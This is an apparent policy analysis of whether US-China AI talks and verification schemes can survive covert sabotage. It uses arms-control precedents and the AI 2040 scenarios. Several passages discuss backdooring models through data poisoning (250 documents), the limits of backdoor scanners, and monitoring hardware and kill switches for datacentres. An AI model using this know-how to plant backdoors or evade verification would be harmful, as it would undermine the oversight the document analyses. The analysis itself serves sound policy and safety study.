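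Inspectors have a better chance of verifying disarmament when they can count the weapons. South Africa announced in 1993 that it had built six nuclear bombs and taken them apart. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) used production records from the country's enrichment plant to work out how much uranium it should have made, then compared that with the amount South Africa declared. A hidden seventh bomb would have left tens of kilograms of uranium missing from the accounts. The records were imperfect and the work took a long time, but the inspectors had amounts of uranium they could add up.

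A backdoor uses no scarce material. In the experiments on pretraining, 250 documents were enough to create a simple backdoor, and nobody can tell from the size of a dataset that 250 of its documents are poisoned. Unlike someone surrendering uranium, a saboteur can also hand over the poisoned documents and keep a copy.

The saboteur may not know everything its sabotage has affected. An agency that posted poisoned pages on the web could list the pages, but not the developers that collected them, the models trained on them or the companies that later adapted those models. Japan has faced a similar problem with the chemical weapons its army abandoned in China in 1945. It agreed to destroy them under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but estimates of their number ranged from several hundred thousand to two million, and the recovery has taken decades. The two countries have still cooperated on the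 work. Poisoned documents can be harder to identify than unearthed shells, however, because they can look like ordinary documents.

A full confession would also harm the saboteur by revealing methods that might still work elsewhere and perhaps exposing an agent inside a Chinese company. The Chinese side would know this and would expect the Americans to hold something back even if they sincerely wanted an agreement.

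The victim can search for itself, but no existing test can show that a model is free of backdoors. How far a search reassures depends on how good it is. If a government thinks there is an even chance that one backdoor remains, and its search would find such a backdoor with probability d, then the chance that one remains after an unsuccessful search is:

P = (1 − d) / (2 − d)

Microsoft's scanner flagged 88 per cent of the simple backdoors in its test. Someone who thought a model had a 50 per cent chance of containing a backdoor would lower that estimate to about 11 per cent if a search that good found nothing. If the search could find only one in five of the subtler kind, the same result would lower the estimate only to 44 per cent.

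Time helps the victim more than searching for a backdoor does, because the backdoor disappears when the developer replaces the model, unless the new model is trained on the same data or on the old model's answers. A victim willing to discard suspect data and train again would eventually have less to fear from an undeclared backdoor than from an undeclared bomb. However, it would have to pay for the retraining, and the saboteur could still plant another backdoor.

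### Spying through the inspections in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created UNSCOM, a commission to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. Iraq complained for years that the inspectors included spies. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. According to the Washington Post, some of the listening equipment was hidden in the system of cameras and relays that UNSCOM used to watch Iraqi sites, and the commission's leaders did not know about it.

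The Iraq case closely matches the fear about monitoring devices in datacentres. Some analysts concluded that information gathered during the inspections helped the United States choose targets when it bombed Iraq in December 1998. Nobody used the cameras to sabotage Iraq, but that would do little to reassure an inspected state.

The harm the spying did to the inspections is harder to judge. Iraq had obstructed them for its own reasons, and had concealed a biological weapons programme until 1995. It stopped cooperating altogether in the autumn of 1998, before the newspapers published the details. In December 1999, partly to repair the damage, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission whose inspectors were UN employees rather than staff on loan from governments. Inspectors did not return until November 2002, under the threat of an American invasion.

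Even with physical weapons, a government that has lied before may be unable to prove that it has stopped. Iraq claimed to have destroyed its forbidden weapons in 1991, but it had done much of this in secret and kept poor records, so inspectors could not confirm it. The United States invaded in 2003, partly on the grounds that Iraq was still hiding stockpiles, and found none.

### The nuclear deal with Iran

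The Iranian case is the best evidence that agreement is still possible after sabotage. By 2012 Iran had suffered Stuxnet and the assassination of several nuclear scientists. It nevertheless signed an interim deal in November 2013 and a full one in July 2015. It agreed to cut its installed centrifuges by about two-thirds and to let IAEA inspectors monitor its enrichment plants and the workshops that made centrifuge parts.

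Iran came to suspect the inspectors, much as the argument predicts. In September 2012 the head of its atomic energy organisation told the IAEA's annual conference that "terrorists and saboteurs" might have infiltrated the agency. He said that explosives had cut the power lines to the enrichment plant at Fordow that August, and that inspectors had asked for an unannounced visit the next morning. His suspicion did not prevent an interim deal 14 months later. Iran badly wanted relief from economic sanctions, and a new president had taken office promising to seek it.

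Later sabotage interfered more directly with inspections. In June 2021 someone attacked a workshop at Karaj that made centrifuge parts. Iran took down the IAEA's cameras there and said it was investigating whether the attackers had used them, a suggestion the agency's director called absurd. Iran did not agree to new cameras until December, and Iranian experts were to examine them first. In July 2025, after Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites, Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency. Those were open military strikes, so they are weaker evidence about the effects of covert sabotage than the events at Karaj.

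An AI agreement between the United States and China would be harder than the one with Iran in two respects. Each country would have to admit the other's inspectors, whereas the countries that had attacked Iran did not have to admit any under that agreement. Each would also need the other to declare its sabotage honestly, because a dormant backdoor gives the victim no sign of whether it has been removed. Iran did not need such a declaration because it could replace the computers at Natanz and see whether the centrifuges stopped breaking.

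### Plan B

*AI 2040*, a scenario by the American research group the AI Futures Project, describes sabotage as one possible path. The group recommends another path, a negotiated slowdown it calls Plan A. Its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, described the alternatives to Plan A in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in late July 2026, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

In Plan B, the United States gives up some of its lead to develop AI more carefully, and tries to degrade Chinese AI so that China does not overtake it in the meantime. Kokotajlo calls these efforts against Chinese AI escalation and says they might include sabotaging Chinese AI systems.

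He attributes the conflict in Plan B to failed negotiations. The United States does not let China verify American compliance, China finds this unacceptable, and they reach no deal. The usual warning is that sabotage will make states refuse inspections, but here the refusal comes before the sabotage. Both can be true, which suggests a cycle in which refusing inspections leads to sabotage and the sabotage makes another refusal more likely.

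The scenario only illustrates how events might unfold, and Kokotajlo's group prefers a different plan. Commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one author said the short scenarios, such as Plan B, were less detailed than the main one and ended ambiguously. They can clarify the choices a president might face, but they are not evidence of how China would behave after an attack.

### Distrust as a reason to negotiate

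Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction expect the fear of sabotage to make governments negotiate. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 offers some precedent. It frightened American and Soviet leaders, and the following year they set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests.

But neither side had suffered a nuclear attack in that crisis. A state that only fears sabotage can hope to avoid it by signing an agreement, whereas a state that has already been sabotaged cannot easily check whether signing will make the sabotage stop. The argument therefore supports threatening sabotage better than carrying it out, and data poisoning makes a poor threat because it has to stay secret.

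Another reply is that states build verification because they do not trust each other, so distrust alone is no reason to give up on an agreement. Under a 1987 treaty, American and Soviet inspectors watched each other's missiles being destroyed while both governments were spying energetically. Kokotajlo points out that during the Second World War, American and Soviet officials planned operations together while Soviet agents spied on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. He thinks a slowdown would similarly need hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact.

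The wartime allies had a common enemy who was already attacking one of them. An AI agreement would probably need leaders on both sides to see uncontrolled AI as a comparable danger. The Soviet spies also stole secrets without damaging the American bomb, so the example shows that cooperation can survive espionage but is little evidence of whether it can survive sabotage.

Verification can replace trust in a rival's claims about its datacentres, but it still depends on trust in the measuring equipment. In Iraq, the measuring system itself was at fault. Past sabotage would therefore matter more for monitoring equipment than for satellite photographs.

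### If China would cheat anyway

Some sceptics think no agreement is worth protecting, because China would break whatever it signed. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog argued that China could gain by accepting Plan A and running a secret project as well, since the deal would slow America down even if the secret project failed. The AI Futures Project puts the chance that such a project would stay hidden and progress fast enough to win at under 10 per cent. That answers the claim that China could win by cheating, but not the reader's point that China could gain even if the secret project failed.

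The sceptics' best precedent is the Soviet Union's violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. Moscow signed the treaty, which had no inspections, in 1972 and then secretly ran the largest germ-weapons programme in history. The Soviet Union also built a radar near Krasnoyarsk in breach of a treaty that both sides monitored by satellite, but American intelligence found it in 1983 and Moscow eventually admitted the violation. These cases suggest that states cheat when they expect to get away with it, which is an argument for verification as much as for giving up on agreements.

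Doubts that America would agree are just as common. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger thezvi lists among the main criticisms that China would never make such a deal and that America wouldn't either.

If an agreement is very unlikely, sabotage has little chance of spoiling one. Friedman reports that *AI 2040* gives Plan A a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening, the range of its authors' individual estimates, and a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years if it does. Together, these figures imply a chance of about 1.6 to 8 per cent that the deal happens and lasts a decade. 80,000 Hours gives a slightly higher range, 5 to 20 per cent, for something like Plan A happening at all.

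If sabotage halved the chance of a lasting deal, the loss would be between one and four percentage points. Someone who thinks an unrestrained race would probably end in catastrophe may consider that far too much to lose for a few months' delay, while someone who expects superintelligence to be far off will think it hardly matters. The calculation leaves out smaller agreements, such as one to report accidents, which are much more likely and which sabotage could also spoil.

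### Promises not to interfere

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty offers a model for protecting verification. Under Article XII, the United States and the Soviet Union would monitor each other with their own satellites and other "national technical means". Each promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or impede it through deliberate concealment.

An AI agreement could adapt the ABM Treaty's clause on verification by forbidding both sides to tamper with the devices and records used to check compliance. It could also protect training data and weights, but that would go well beyond the treaty, which protected the means of monitoring weapons and not the weapons themselves. This broader promise would be harder to enforce because poisoned data can go unnoticed for years, whereas a satellite's owner soon notices if someone blinds it. Still, the victim of a later operation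 could point to a broken promise without having to argue about whether international law forbids data poisoning.

An annex to the Iran nuclear deal provided for training to help Iran protect its nuclear facilities against sabotage. Governments that wanted an AI agreement could likewise share methods for finding poisoned data and backdoors. This would be more convincing than a promise not to sabotage, because an agency that shared good detection methods would give up some of its own means of attack.

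The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a more ambitious agreement, led by the United States and China, to stop the development of superintelligence. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, MIRI's Aaron Scher describes an international body that would monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large-scale training and restrict some research. He acknowledges that inspectors would find it hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

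Scher also considers how to punish violators, including by sanctions and the destruction of infrastructure. An agreement of this kind would still allow attacks on AI programmes, but only under set conditions. A state that destroyed a datacentre after the international body found a violation would act openly and for a stated reason, whereas a victim of covert poisoning has to guess who attacked and why. But governments would have to keep the means of attack ready, and a victim of earlier sabotage might doubt that they would wait for a finding before using them.

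### Jointly checked equipment

Some forms of monitoring require less access than others. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that governments could control AI by tracking the movement of advanced chips, modifying the chips' design, or both. A state that fears sabotage could accept shipment tracking more easily, because inspectors can count crates without touching a working computer, whereas a modified chip sits inside the datacentre. China has already summoned Nvidia over alleged "kill switches" in its chips, though it has published no evidence of any.

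*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford, finds that states could probably verify compliance with rules on AI development in datacentres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would combine narrow-purpose monitoring hardware with a datacentre that both sides had verified, where they could run checks on confidential data without revealing it.

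A device that only measures a chip's activity is cheaper than a general computer and has less room for hidden functions. Before accepting a large batch of these devices, each side's engineers could choose some at random and take them apart, so a government that had tampered with any would risk exposure. If one device in 50 contained hidden hardware, and inspectors recognised it every time, a random sample of 100 would have about an 87 per cent chance of including at least one. Inspectors have no comparable procedure for a model's weights.

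The cost of verification seems manageable. According to 80,000 Hours, *AI 2040* estimates that the first verification hardware would cost a few billion dollars and add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new datacentre. *AI 2040* also proposes that, besides placing datacentres where the rival could destroy them, the two governments might give each other kill switches for the computing power added since signing. Both sides would know that the switches existed and what they could destroy, which they would not with an undeclared backdoor. But a victim of sabotage would find kill switches much harder to accept than the expense. If Beijing had just found that America had poisoned its models, it would probably refuse to let Washington hold such a switch.

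### Xiao Qian's warning

In May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, the first since May 2024. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warned on 3 September that mutual suspicion was already endangering talks (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026).

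Xiao lists actions on both sides. The United States had restricted imports of Chinese humanoid robots and power inverters on security grounds and was considering further reviews of Chinese models. China had issued its warning about Claude Code, and Alibaba had banned the tool. Xiao wrote that if such actions continued, they could start a cycle of escalation that undermined the dialogue. None of them was a response to proven sabotage of a model, so Xiao's warning is about the effects of suspicion alone.

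Xiao also worries that one government could mistake an AI accident for a deliberate attack and retaliate before it had the facts. The essay's example of useful cooperation is Hugging Face's response to a break-in, which the company reportedly contained with help from an open model made by the Chinese developer Z.ai. An American company that feared Chinese backdoors might not have used that model.

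The essay recommends starting with designated emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and avoiding new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks.

### The US-Chinese incident channel

Three weeks later, on 25 September, the White House said the two countries had established a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, and had agreed to set up a channel for incidents. China's text of the following day called it an AI dialogue but was otherwise much the same. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The announcement came 17 days after American agencies had advised developers to alter their answers to suspected Chinese distillers, so the level of suspicion Xiao described did not prevent a modest agreement.

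The channel's usefulness depends on details that the September announcement left open. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Stephen Wu, an investor, who asked whether the text defined an incident and who would be at each end of the channel. A stolen model, an intrusion by an AI agent and a market crash could each count as an incident. The definition matters for sabotage because a developer that finds a strange fault in its model will not know at first whether the cause was an accident or an attack.

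An American-Soviet agreement of 1971 suggests how to deal with this. It required each side to notify the other of accidents that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and of signs of interference with its missile warning systems if these could create a risk of nuclear war. An AI channel could similarly require governments to report suspected tampering before anyone had established its cause. The accused government could then deny responsibility or start its own investigation while the matter was still private. It might lie, or it might not yet know that one of its own companies' agents was to blame, as happened at OpenAI in July.

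According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the November summit in Shenzhen that the talks should create a direct channel for serious incidents and help the two sides exchange methods for testing models. He also said they should have no illusions about their differences. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Xiao had advised against this kind of timing, but the meeting went ahead.

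The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the United States and China promised greater cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims that they agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety but does not specify them. The reports of the summit describe neither a working incident channel nor an agreed definition of an incident, and at the start of December the channel had been promised but was not yet operating.
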